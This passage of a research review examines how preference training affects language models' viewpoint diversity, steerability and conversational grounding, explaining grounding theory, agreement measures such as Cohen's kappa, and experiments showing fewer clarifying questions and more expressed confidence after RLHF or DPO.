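Most steering failures occurred on questions where the model also failed to recognise the matching answer, so refusal to follow the instruction explains only a small share. But the failure to recognise answers may not be what causes the steering failures. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on the majority answers of liberal or conservative Americans to political survey questions, and steerability fell from 46 to 31 per cent even though recognition rose from 13 to 33 per cent.

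The loss was also much smaller when the models answered in their own words. A GPT-5.6 judge rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 7 meant full agreement with the requested side and 4 was neutral. When told to argue against its training, Llama scored 6.28 before SFT and 5.12 afterwards, so it could still argue for a position that it almost never chose when given two options.

The recovery in the table's last column came from training on recognition questions alone, without any instruction to adopt a view. Steerability recovered after a few updates, and in free text it rose slightly above its original level. This suggests that the ability had become hard to reach but had not disappeared. The evidence is not conclusive, because the recognition questions were worded much like the steering instructions, so training on them may have taught the model to follow those instructions. The extra training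 also had a drawback, as the judge accepted only 87 per cent of the free-text answers as usable.

### Choosing the mix of viewpoints

Restoring steerability leaves the default almost as narrow as before, which matters because most users never ask for another view. Stance-distribution matching lets the developer choose the default mix. Let m be the share of each viewpoint in the model's answers and q the developer's target. Dierking and colleagues add a second penalty, with weight w, to the usual objective:

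average reward − β KL(p ‖ p₀) − w KL(m ‖ q)

At the optimum, the share of a viewpoint s is proportional to

m_RLHF(s)^(β/(β + w)) × q(s)^(w/(β + w)),

where m_RLHF is the mix that ordinary RLHF would produce. The relative probabilities of answers that express the same viewpoint do not change.

Suppose the two answers in the earlier 60/40 example express different viewpoints. At β = 0.1, the more popular viewpoint's share is 98 per cent under ordinary RLHF and 59 per cent with an even target and w = 1. Reducing β to almost zero would bring the share close to 100 per cent under ordinary RLHF, but would raise it only to 60 per cent with the even target.

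In practice, one language model decides which prompts involve the chosen value, and another rates the position of each answer on a seven-point scale. The method then compares the mix of ratings across all those prompts with the target. Dierking and colleagues tested it in two runs that started from a Llama 3 SFT model. Each run rewarded one side of one value and set a target mix for another:

| | Default on the rewarded value | Divergence from the target mix on the other value |
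|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 43% → 97% | 0.58 → 0.24 |
| Run 2 | 82% → 91% | 1.12 → 0.67 |

The models became more one-sided on the rewarded value but moved closer to the target on the other value. In the second run, most of the improvement came from fewer neutral answers, and many questions involved both values, so the reward worked against the target.

Because the method pools answers across prompts, it may increase across-input diversity without increasing per-input diversity. A model could match an even target by always recommending detailed plans for trips and flexible plans for weddings. The same judge rated the answers during training and in the final test, so some of the measured improvement could reflect the judge's quirks. Dierking and colleagues have not yet tested whether the method preserves steerability.

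## What conversational grounding is and how it is measured

A model that can still write a good nursing résumé will do so only if the conversation has established that the user is a nurse. Establishing such facts is part of conversational grounding. Researchers mostly test whether preference training weakens grounding by counting how often a model's responses include open checks of understanding, such as a question to the user. The theory behind these counts comes from psychologists who studied conversations between people.

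AI researchers also use the word "grounding" in two other ways. One concerns how words connect to the things they stand for. Harnad posed this problem in 1990 with the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, which defines words only with other words. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models, particularly those trained with RLHF, can overcome this problem. RLHF could therefore improve grounding in this sense while weakening it in the conversational sense.

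"Grounding" can also mean basing text on outside sources, such as documents and databases. A résumé that takes every date correctly from the user's old CV is grounded in this sense, even if it is for the wrong job. *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021) argues that the psychologists' definition is broad enough to include links between text and a knowledge base or an image, but a model can do well at one kind of grounding and badly at another.

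### When something counts as shared

Common ground is what the people in a conversation mutually take to be known and understood. Saying something is not enough to add it to the common ground. *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) divides each contribution into a presentation phase, in which one person says something, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it.

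Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, illustrate this with a recorded exchange in which a man asked a woman whether she and her husband had a car. She replied "have a car?", he said "yeah", and she said no. He had spoken the whole question in his first turn, but succeeded in asking it only when she understood it and began to answer. The acceptance phase ends when both people believe the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes", a standard Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion.

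Clark and Schaefer list five kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. The listener keeps paying attention.
2. The listener goes on to a relevant next contribution, such as an answer.
3. The listener acknowledges what the speaker said, with a nod or "uh huh".
4. The listener demonstrates understanding, for example with a paraphrase.
5. The listener repeats the speaker's words exactly.

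In *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*, Traum disputes how evidence of understanding is ranked. He argues that a paraphrase is usually better evidence than a repetition, because someone can repeat words without understanding them.

An answer counts as evidence because it shows how the listener understood the question. In one of Clark and Schaefer's recordings, someone asked who "evaluates" a property, and the other person named the building society's surveyor. The questioner then explained that they meant who sets the sale price. Similarly, a model that immediately writes a marketing résumé shows how it interpreted the request, and the user can correct it. The theory therefore does not require a clarifying question before every answer.

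### Why people sometimes skip the checking

People check for understanding less when a misunderstanding would do little harm. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) proposes that the two people in a conversation try to minimise their joint effort. A speaker may offer a rough description and let the listener ask about it, because this takes less joint effort than finding a perfect description first.

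How much effort grounding is worth depends on the purpose of the conversation. Clark and Brennan report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70 per cent of the time, since one wrong digit makes a number useless. Few people would check the details of gossip this way.

Traum expresses the trade-off as a formula. Let "groundedness" be how well the two people have established a piece of information. Then the value of an act that helps to establish it is proportional to

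importance × (groundedness after the act − groundedness before it) / cost.

Suppose getting a résumé right is ten times as important as getting a joke right, so their importance is 10 and 1. Asking what the user wants would raise groundedness from 0.4 to 0.9 and take 2 units of effort. The value of asking is the task's importance times the gain in groundedness, divided by the effort. This is 10 × 0.5/2 = 2.5 for the résumé and 1 × 0.5/2 = 0.25 for the joke. If the user has already named the job, groundedness for the résumé starts at 0.85, and the value of asking falls to 10 × 0.05/2 = 0.25.

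The effort that grounding takes depends on the medium. Traum reports that more than 93 per cent of substantive turns in one set of spoken problem-solving dialogues drew a response that helped with grounding. The figure was 41 per cent in a mystery-solving task that people carried out by typing in a virtual world. Typing an acknowledgment takes more effort than saying "uh huh", and text stays on the screen for people to reread. We should therefore not expect a chat assistant to match the rates found in speech.

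### Four kinds of grounding act

A grounding act is an utterance that builds or checks common ground. Suppose a user asks an assistant for a résumé "for the job at the Mercury". The assistant asks, "Do you mean the newspaper?" This is a clarification, which checks the meaning of something the user said. The user says yes, and the assistant replies "I see", which is an acknowledgment. The assistant then asks, "How long have you been a reporter?" This is a follow-up question, which seeks further information. The user answers, "No, I meant the job in advertising sales." This is a repair, which corrects a misunderstanding.

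Clarifications and follow-ups are both usually questions, so they are easy to confuse. The "O.K." test distinguishes them by putting an acknowledgment before the question. "OK. How long have you been a reporter?" sounds natural, so the question is a follow-up. In "OK. Do you mean the newspaper?", the speaker claims to understand and then asks what the user meant. This sounds odd, so the question is a clarification.

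*A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications* (Benotti and Blackburn, 2021) shows that the simple test sometimes fails. In the paper's example, someone following directions on a map says, "Ok. So you want me to go above the carpenter?" This sounds natural even though the question checks the meaning of the instruction, because "OK" can mean as little as "I heard you". The revised test replaces "OK" with a claim to have done what the speaker wanted. "OK, I did it. So you want me to go above the carpenter?" sounds odd, so the revised test correctly identifies the question as a clarification.

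The two tests give different labels to the most obvious question to ask someone who wants a résumé, "What job is it for?" The simple test labels it a follow-up because "OK. What job is it for?" sounds natural, while the revised test labels it a clarification because "OK, I've written it. What job is it for?" sounds odd. A low clarification rate in a study that uses the simple test therefore does not mean that a model fails to ask for missing details, because the study may count those questions as follow-ups.

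Sometimes the purpose of a question becomes clear only in the next few turns. In another of Benotti and Blackburn's examples, a man mentions "spunyarn" and his listener says, "Spunyarn?" He assumes the listener is checking the word, so he confirms it. The listener then asks what spunyarn is.

### Rate and agreement

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) turned these ideas into measures for language models. They used written conversations between two people, one of whom had the role of an expert, such as a teacher or an emotional supporter. At each of the expert's turns, a model received the conversation so far and wrote the next message, which the researchers compared with the one the person had written. The conversation then continued with the person's message, not the model's, so the model and the person always responded to the same history.

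They counted clarifications, follow-ups and acknowledgments, and left out repair. The first measure is the rate of each act, which is the percentage of messages that contain it. The second is grounding agreement, or how far the model uses an act at the same turns as the person. They measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

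Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level expected by chance and negative for anything worse.

Suppose that over 100 turns the person and the model each ask 20 questions, at most one per turn, and both ask at 8 of the turns. Only the person asks at 12 turns, only the model at another 12, and neither at the remaining 68. They agree on 8 + 68 = 76 turns, or 76 per cent. If each asked at random 20 per cent of the time, both would ask at 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of turns and neither at 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent, so chance agreement is 68 per cent. Kappa is (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.25.

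The table compares this model with five others. The person always asks at the same 20 turns.

| Model | Questions | At the same turn as the person | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks as often as the person | 20 | 8 | 76% | 68% | 0.25 |
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Always asks | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Nearly always asks | 90 | 19 | 28% | 26% | 0.03 |
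| Asks whenever the person does, plus 20 more times | 40 | 20 | 80% | 56% | 0.55 |
| Asks only when the person does, but misses 12 turns | 8 | 8 | 88% | 75% | 0.52 |

Researchers need both the rate and kappa to judge how a model asks questions. A model that always asks has the highest possible rate, but its kappa is 0, the same as that of a model that never asks. Kappa alone doesn't show whether a model asks too much or too little. In the last two rows, one model asks twice as often as the person and the other less than half as often, yet their kappas are nearly the same.

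### What these measures miss

There is more than one good time to use a grounding act. To measure how much people differ, Shaikh and colleagues gave 50 of the emotional-support conversations to pairs of therapists or counsellors, who each wrote the next message independently. Kappa between them was only 0.36 for follow-ups, 0.29 for acknowledgments and 0.48 for clarifications, so a model's kappa of 0.25 may be fairly close to what a competent person would achieve. The comparison is imperfect because the therapists' messages were compared with each other, while a model's messages are compared with those of the original supporter, who may have known things that were not in the text.

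Kappa is also unstable for rare acts. The therapists' messages contained only four clarifications. The reported value of 0.48 is exactly what results if one person in each pair accounted for one of the four and the other for three, with one turn in common. Without that match, kappa would have been −0.03. Shaikh and colleagues warn that 0.48 may be inflated.

A language model does the labelling, which adds further error. Shaikh and colleagues gave GPT-4 some labelled examples and tested it on conversations that two of the researchers had labelled by hand. Its average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false labels, was 0.89. Its score for clarifications was 0.85, but the test contained only 32 of them, including five from the emotional-support conversations. People wrote the test messages, and if GPT-4 is worse at labelling text by other models, the comparison between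 models and people could be biased in either direction.

Each message gets only one label, although Traum points out that an utterance can perform several grounding acts at once. An acknowledgment counts only if it is the message's sole purpose. A supporter who writes just "I see" is credited with an acknowledgment, but a model that writes "I understand" and then gives three paragraphs of advice is not. Because chat models tend to write long messages, this rule probably lowers their measured rate of acknowledgment. The rule may still be sensible, since a stock phrase before a long answer is weak evidence of understanding.

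The most basic limit of measuring grounding acts is that they are not the same as understanding. A model could ask whether the user means the newspaper, be told yes, and then write a résumé for a car dealer, and it would still get credit for a clarification. A model that guessed correctly and wrote the right résumé straight away would get none.

### Measuring whether the conversation works

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving a person and a model a task that they can complete only if they understand each other. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) uses a puzzle in which one partner, the Helper, sees a target pattern of four pieces. The other, the Worker, has 24 pieces, many of them similar, and has to rebuild the pattern from the Helper's typed instructions. Each pair solves a practice puzzle and then four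 more that reuse the same pieces, so the partners can agree on short names for them.

In half of the sessions, the Helper also receives a picture of the Worker's board after each message. In the other half, the partners have only words. Earlier studies of pairs of people found that hiding the board makes them check more. The benchmark records whether the finished pattern is exactly right, how many words the partners use, how they refer to the pieces, and how often they clarify, repair or accept what the other has written.

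Poelitz and colleagues tested the benchmark with 40 people, half as Helpers and half as Workers, each paired with GPT-4.1. As expected, pairs solved more puzzles when the Helper could see the board. But when the board was hidden and the human was the Helper, the partners used fewer clarifications and repairs, even though they needed them more. The transcripts suggest that people may have stopped checking because it did not help. When GPT-4.1 was the Helper and a person asked "is that right?", it replied that it could not see the board and went on to the next piece.

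The results also show that a count of grounding acts can mislead. When the Helper could see the board, Workers asked fewer clarifying questions from one puzzle to the next, which in pairs of people is usually a sign of growing common ground. But the Helpers kept having to make repairs, and the pairs solved no more of the later puzzles than of the earlier ones.

Task success is also an imperfect measure of grounding, because a pair can fail for other reasons. For example, GPT-4.1 may have misread the pictures or lost track of the board. The study also had only ten people for each combination of role and view, and it tested only one model, which newer models have since surpassed.

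Comparing models with pairs of people on the same task helps show what good grounding would look like. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked one partner to describe 12 baskets with no obvious names so that the other could put them in the right order. Each pair did this four times with the same baskets. From one round to the next, pairs of people gained about 4 percentage points of accuracy and used about 75 fewer words. Two copies of GPT-5.2, with reasoning switched off, lost about 5 points per round. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy fell by about 15 points per round.

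Zeng and colleagues also measured what percentage of the words in each description came from the previous round's description of the same basket. If "tall round basket with leather handles" becomes "leather handles", the overlap is 100 per cent. It is also 100 per cent if the partner repeats the full description every time. Efficient partners reuse words but also drop the ones they no longer need, so the measure has to be read together with the length of the descriptions.

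Another approach uses test cases where the right time to ask is known in advance. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of conversation histories to test AI agents that act on a user's behalf. In both histories, the agent offers to decline future sales pitches without asking. The user accepts the offer in one and ignores it in the other. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it in the first case and ask the user in the second. It gets credit only if it does both, so an agent that always asks or always acts scores 0.

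Chen and colleagues tested four models with several memory systems, and the best score was 0.23. An agent that tossed a coin between acting and asking would average 0.25. Even with the full conversation history, no model scored above 0.14, so forgetting does not explain the failures. The test does not depend on one person's timing, but it measures only whether an agent treats an ignored proposal as agreed. It does not measure whether a model detects that a request for a résumé leaves out the job.

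## Whether preference training reduces grounding

Chat models use fewer grounding acts than people, but the evidence that preference training is responsible comes mostly from experiments on two small models. Shaikh and colleagues ran these experiments in the paper that introduced the rate and agreement measures. They first compared GPT-3.5 with people on 100 conversations from each of three datasets, covering emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity donations. GPT-3.5 played the supporter, teacher or persuader, following a short instruction such as to act as a therapist.

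| Percentage of messages | People | GPT-3.5 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support: follow-ups | 27.9 | 10.8 | 0.12 |
| Emotional support: acknowledgments | 12.9 | 1.1 | 0.03 |
| Emotional support: clarifications | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teaching: follow-ups | 12.0 | 11.6 | 0.17 |
| Teaching: acknowledgments | 16.6 | 5.7 | 0.18 |
| Teaching: clarifications | 3.8 | 0.6 | 0.00 |
| Persuasion: follow-ups | 8.2 | 1.7 | 0.03 |
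| Persuasion: acknowledgments | 6.1 | 1.8 | 0.26 |
| Persuasion: clarifications | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The paper reports that GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5 per cent less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. This is the mean of the reductions for follow-ups (64.3 per cent), acknowledgments (83.4) and clarifications (84.8), so the rare clarifications have the same weight as the common follow-ups. Each message has only one label, so the rates can also be added, which shows that GPT-3.5 used 73 per cent fewer grounding acts than people in emotional support and 76 per cent fewer in persuasion, but only 45 per cent fewer in teaching. It asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did, though mostly at different points in the lesson.

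The researchers also read 160 cases in which a person had used a grounding act and the model had not. Of those they could classify, 44 per cent lacked an acknowledgment that would have shown empathy, 39 per cent a follow-up and 17 per cent a clarification. In one conversation, someone leaving for a new job wrote that their friends at work were upset about it. The human supporter asked whether they were happy about the new position. GPT-3.5 expressed sympathy and gave advice about communication.

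Comparing GPT-3.5 with human supporters doesn't identify the cause, because they differ in much more than preference training. Comparing OpenAI's models with each other is only a little more informative. In emotional support, an instruction-following version of GPT-3.5 trained by an older procedure asked follow-up questions in 29 per cent of its messages, compared with 11 per cent for the chat version and 12 per cent for GPT-4. OpenAI has not published enough about their training to show which difference mattered.

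### Before and after preference training

To separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference training, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open model, in two stages. They first fine-tuned it on UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations, and saved ten checkpoints. They then ran DPO on the preference pairs in UltraFeedback, starting from the checkpoint with the highest grounding agreement, and saved ten more. They used each checkpoint to generate the supporter's messages in the emotional-support conversations.

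Agreement with the human supporters, measured by kappa, showed no trend during SFT but fell during DPO. The correlations between DPO training steps and kappa were −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.89 for acknowledgments and −0.78 for clarifications.

The team also tested Llama 7B models from Archangel, a collection released for comparing training methods. These had learned from human preferences, in a mixture of HH-RLHF, Reddit votes and the OpenAssistant dataset. The table gives rates as percentages of messages, with kappa after the slash:

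| Model | Follow-ups | Acknowledgments | Clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| Mistral: SFT | 20.0 / 0.18 | 12.1 / 0.27 | 0.5 / 0.12 |
| Mistral: SFT and DPO | 16.0 / 0.15 | 19.1 / 0.19 | 0.9 / 0.10 |
| Llama: base | 15.6 / 0.18 | 15.3 / 0.23 | 3.0 / 0.14 |
| Llama: SFT | 15.2 / 0.19 | 16.7 / 0.29 | 2.2 / 0.14 |
| Llama: SFT and DPO | 11.2 / 0.12 | 16.1 / 0.18 | 2.1 / 0.05 |
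| Llama: SFT and PPO | 12.1 / 0.13 | 14.1 / 0.20 | 2.6 / 0.07 |

The Mistral figures do not support Shaikh and colleagues' conclusion that preference training reduces grounding acts regardless of the base model or algorithm. DPO lowered the rate of follow-ups but raised the rates of acknowledgments and clarifications, and the total rose from 32.6 to 36.0 per 100 messages. Agreement, however, fell for all three acts.

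The rates and kappas together give a rough idea of why agreement with the human supporters fell after DPO. Kappa fell for follow-ups because Mistral asked too few. Messages with a follow-up at a point where the human supporter also asked one dropped from about 9 to about 7 in every 100. The share of the model's follow-ups that matched a human one stayed at around 45 per cent, so it timed its questions about as well as before. Kappa fell for acknowledgments because the model gave too many. The number that matched a human one rose slightly, from about 4.5 to 5.1 per 100 messages, while the number at other points nearly doubled, from 7.6 to 14.0. Only the drop in follow-ups fits the idea that preference training makes a model respond as if it had already understood.

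The changes in clarifications are too small to interpret. The 100 conversations contain at most about 1,100 supporter messages, so the rates amount to roughly five clarifications before DPO and ten after it.

The Llama results fit the paper's conclusion better. Compared with SFT alone, kappa fell by an average of 39.0 per cent with PPO and 42.5 per cent with DPO (the published kappas give a DPO fall nearer 46 per cent). The rates fell by an average of 7.0 per cent with PPO and 12.1 per cent with DPO. The PPO average combines falls of 20 per cent in follow-ups and 16 per cent in acknowledgments with a rise of 15 per cent in clarifications.

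These effects are small next to the gap between GPT-3.5 and people. Llama used about 34 grounding acts per 100 messages both as a base model and after SFT, and about 29 after either kind of preference training, a drop of about 5. GPT-3.5 used 12, which is 32 fewer than the human supporters' 44. Either OpenAI's preference training had a much stronger effect, or something else in how GPT-3.5 was built accounts for most of its gap.

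### How far to trust the trend

Shaikh and colleagues report that all three Mistral correlations are statistically significant (p < 0.05). With ten independent measurements, any correlation stronger than about −0.63 would meet that threshold. But the ten checkpoints are not independent, because they come from one training run and each starts from the weights of the one before. A quantity that drifts at random during a run will often correlate this strongly with time. The three correlations are also not separate tests, because they come from the same checkpoints and conversations. Several runs with different random seeds would better show how much agreement varies by chance.

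The choice of starting point may also exaggerate the drop. If someone measures ten checkpoints with some error and picks the one that scores highest, its true agreement is probably a little lower than its score, so the next measurement will tend to be lower even if training does nothing. This would affect a comparison of the SFT and DPO models more than the downward trend within DPO. The confidence intervals for the two models overlap widely. For acknowledgments, where kappa fell most, it was 0.27 ± 0.10 for SFT and 0.19 ± 0.08 for DPO.

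With Llama, kappa fell for every act under both algorithms, which makes chance a less likely explanation. These results also address the objection that the Mistral run used only AI-generated preferences. But they cover just one finished model per method, and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

The stage-by-stage tests cover only emotional support, where a good reply often asks about feelings or shows that the supporter is listening. Helping with a résumé is different because the assistant needs to find out which job it is for, and preference data probably contain many more requests like this than counselling sessions. Both models have 7 billion parameters and are several generations old. If GPT-4's labelling errors depend on a model's style, a change of style during DPO could be mistaken for a change in grounding.

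### Why an answer might beat a question

The proposed mechanism is that raters usually judge a single message and never see what a question would have led to. Suppose a user asks for a résumé that could equally well be for either of two jobs. The right résumé is worth 1 to the user and the wrong one 0, so guessing is worth 0.5 on average. Asking first leads to the right résumé, but answering takes effort, which subtracts 0.1 and leaves 0.9. A rater who sees only the next message compares a finished résumé with a question. If the rater did not write the request, a résumé for either job may look fine, so the guess could get almost full marks. In that case, the comparison teaches the model to guess, even though asking is better for the user.

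Zhang and colleagues, who proposed this explanation, tested part of it. They trained three models to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous factual queries and sampled several questions per query. A reward model fitted to 3.8 million single-turn comparisons ranked these questions, and DPO on its rankings changed the accuracy of the final answers (F1, out of 100) by +2.4, −0.6 and +0.7 points for the three models. Ranking the questions instead by the answers that followed a simulated user's reply raised F1 by 6.9, 5.0 and 5.1 points. A single message's score therefore seems to contain little information about which question is useful. But nearly all the candidates were questions, so the test does not show whether the reward model would rank a direct answer above a question.

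Shaikh and colleagues tested whether the training data favours answers without questions. In UltraFeedback, questions appeared in 13.77 per cent of preferred answers and 18.35 per cent of rejected ones, and the dataset is large enough to rule out chance. Questions were also scarce in the SFT data, appearing in 11.83 per cent of UltraChat samples.

The gap in UltraFeedback is small, but the training objective magnifies small gaps. If questions occur independently in the two answers of a pair, then among pairs where only one answer has a question, the answer without one is preferred about 58 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.34 in the Bradley-Terry model. At β = 0.1, the optimal model's odds of asking a question would be about 30 times lower than the reference model's, so a model that asked in 20 per cent of its messages would then ask in fewer than 1 per cent. Mistral's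 follow-ups fell only from 20 to 16 per cent. Training may have stopped far short of the optimum, or the model may not have learned to avoid questions as such.

The questions themselves may not have lowered the ratings. The count includes rhetorical questions, closing offers of more help, and questions users asked the model to write, such as those for a job interview. Rejected answers may also come more often from weaker models, whose questions may be pointless. GPT-4, rather than people, supplied UltraFeedback's preferences.

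The mechanism also doesn't easily explain the result for acknowledgments. Someone who judges one message at a time should find a bare "I see" even less complete than a question, yet Mistral used more acknowledgments after DPO.

### What human raters reward

Better evidence about people comes from a method that finds patterns in preference data without a predefined list of features. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues took the difference between the embeddings of the two answers in each pair. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe that difference with about four of 32 possible features. A language model then named each feature from examples, and a regression estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with the difference in length held constant. They applied the method to seven datasets after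 removing questions with one correct answer.

In HH-RLHF, the answers in 24 per cent of pairs differed in whether they gave direct advice or asked clarifying questions. Giving direct advice raised the win rate by 7 percentage points, roughly from 46.5 to 53.5 per cent. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting, instead of answering directly, lowered the win rate by 14 points. Because HH-RLHF was part of the Llama models' training data, these results are the closest link between raters' choices and a measured loss of grounding.

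The link is still indirect because the regression finds only correlations. Raters may have disliked something else about the answers with questions, such as their lack of useful information. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn to avoid a feature even if that feature did not cause the raters' choice. They list clarifying questions and uncertainty among the features at risk, because raters may want a helpful answer where one is possible, while the model learns to avoid any sign of doubt.

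Raters' preferences also vary with the setting. On Reddit, a definitive, unqualified answer had a win rate 8 points higher. In PRISM, where people talked to models about contested topics, asserting a definitive opinion lowered the win rate by 8 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, making the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances changed the win rate by only 1 point. A general human dislike of tentative replies would not produce this pattern.

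Length is an obvious confounder, because a clarifying question is usually much shorter than an answer. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length had the strongest association with people's ratings of any feature tested. Movva and colleagues controlled for length, but the count of questions in UltraFeedback was not adjusted for it and could be biased in either direction. A reply that consists only of a question may lose because it is short, but a long answer has more room to include a question. If preferred answers tend to be longer, one would expect them to contain more questions.

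*Dataset Featurization* (2025) used a different automatic method on HH-RLHF and found that "implies a misunderstanding" had the second-largest weight of 50 features, at −0.215. This result is hard to interpret because the label could describe a reply that checks a possible misunderstanding or one that plainly misreads the request, which raters should mark down.

Preference training may even encourage too many questions in some settings. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes penalties added to a reward model for clinical counselling. One penalises replies that ask two or more questions at once, and others penalise questions that use hypotheticals or softening phrases. These penalties imply that such replies had been scoring too well. A reward model for counselling can evidently favour the follow-up questions that general preference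 data seem to discourage, although it may favour them in a form that overwhelms the person answering.

### Expressed uncertainty

A model that says "I'm not sure which job you mean" is expressing uncertainty and trying to establish common ground. Most research on expressed uncertainty concerns doubt about facts, as in "I'm not sure, but maybe it's Nouakchott". This research is indirect evidence about grounding, because raters who penalise doubt about facts might also penalise doubt about what the user means.

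Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave models multiple-choice questions and counted expressions of certainty and uncertainty in their replies. In the GPT-3 family, the base model davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, expressed certainty more often. The Llama 2 chat models differed from their base models in the same way, but they had gone through both SFT and RLHF, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

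The researchers then looked for the cause in a reward model from OpenAssistant. They used it to score replies to questions about capital cities. Each reply was only an opening phrase, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86. If the Bradley-Terry formula applied to these scores, raters would choose a plain opening over an uncertain one 99.7 per cent of the time.

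The preference data contain a weaker bias against uncertainty than the reward model's scores. Zhou and colleagues examined four datasets used to train the reward model, one of them synthetic. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 4.47 per cent of the chosen texts and 5.02 per cent of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose uncertain texts 9 per cent less often than plain ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters did not simply favour confident language. The reward model may have exaggerated a mild dislike of uncertainty, or the strange half-sentences in the test may have produced unreliable scores.

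*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) provides further evidence for the finding about reward models. It reports that every reward model tested favoured responses that stated high confidence, though to varying degrees. It also found that RLHF-trained models stated too much confidence on all five question sets, which included school maths and science.

Preference data may not be the only source of the bias towards overconfidence. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) found that the use of expressions of uncertainty varies by domain, and suggests that a model's wording will depend on its training data and the context as well as on how uncertain it is. If so, a model could learn from the example answers in SFT when to sound sure, whether or not it has good reason to be. The paper argues that RLHF amplifies biases towards overconfidence, but it bases this claim on earlier findings about reward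 models and preference data.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how people react to such expressions. Participants saw trivia questions with only the start of an AI system's reply, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on it about 90 per cent of the time when the opening was confident or plain, and looked it up about 90 per cent of the time when the opening was uncertain. A plain answer therefore conveys confidence even without words that express certainty. Someone who receives a finished résumé without being asked any questions may similarly assume that it was written for the job they had in mind.

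### Changing the instructions or the reward

If preference training only reduces a model's tendency to ask questions, a prompt might be enough to restore it. Shaikh and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions and to acknowledge what the other person said, but not to overdo it. In the emotional-support conversations, its follow-up rate rose from 11 to 42 per cent, well above the human supporters' 28 per cent.

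They consider the gain in agreement minimal, which understates the result for follow-ups. Kappa rose from 0.12 to 0.26, higher than for any other model they tested and closer to the 0.36 between pairs of therapists. The rates and kappas imply that, of the points where the human supporter asked a follow-up, GPT-3.5 asked one at about 18 per cent without the prompt and about 64 per cent with it. The prompt also made it ask many more questions at other points. It had much less effect on the other acts. Acknowledgments rose from 1.1 to 2.5 per cent. Clarifications rose from 0 to 1.2 per cent, but the slightly negative kappa (−0.02) means that practically none of them came where a person had asked for clarification.

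The prompting test shows that the chat model could still ask follow-ups, but not why it seldom did so by default. A more direct test would change only the preference labels on answers that ask questions. Movva and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on refusals. In data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, voters often preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. Reversing the labels on 1,000 such pairs raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, with no measurable loss elsewhere. Researchers could likewise reverse the labels on pairs in which one answer asks a clarifying question, then compare the grounding of a model trained on the original labels with that of one trained on the reversed labels.

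*Abstain-R1* (2026) comes close to this design, but uses checkable rewards instead of preferences. It trained models to decline unanswerable questions and then clarify the problem, and varied the penalty for declining answerable ones. With no penalty, the model was best at declining and clarifying when it should, but it also declined many more answerable questions, and its accuracy on them dropped sharply. Adding the penalty reversed most of this. Changing the reward alone can therefore change how readily a model declines to answer.

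## Grounding in later models and ways to train for it

The experiments that link preference training to weaker grounding used two small models and conversations about emotional support. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) labelled grounding acts in real chat logs to see how grounding works in everyday use. They took about 55,000 conversations from WildChat and 13,000 from Microsoft's Bing Chat, both of which ran on OpenAI models. For comparison, they used 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, in which one person plays a customer booking, for example, a hotel or a train, and another plays the assistant.

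### Who checks for understanding in real chats

GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns. The table compares the two kinds of conversation:

| | OpenAI model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| User's turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| User's follow-ups for each one by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |
| Assistant's turns that give more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
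| User's turns that repair or rephrase | 23% | 7% |

Shaikh and colleagues emphasise that people clarify three times as often as models and ask about sixteen times as many follow-ups. But the people in this comparison are users, and the models are assistants, which is a different role. "Can you make it longer?" counts as a follow-up, and an assistant has little reason to ask anything similar. The human assistants in MultiWOZ are a fairer comparison, and they also clarified in only 2 per cent of their turns. The logs therefore contain no evidence that models clarify less than people in the same role.

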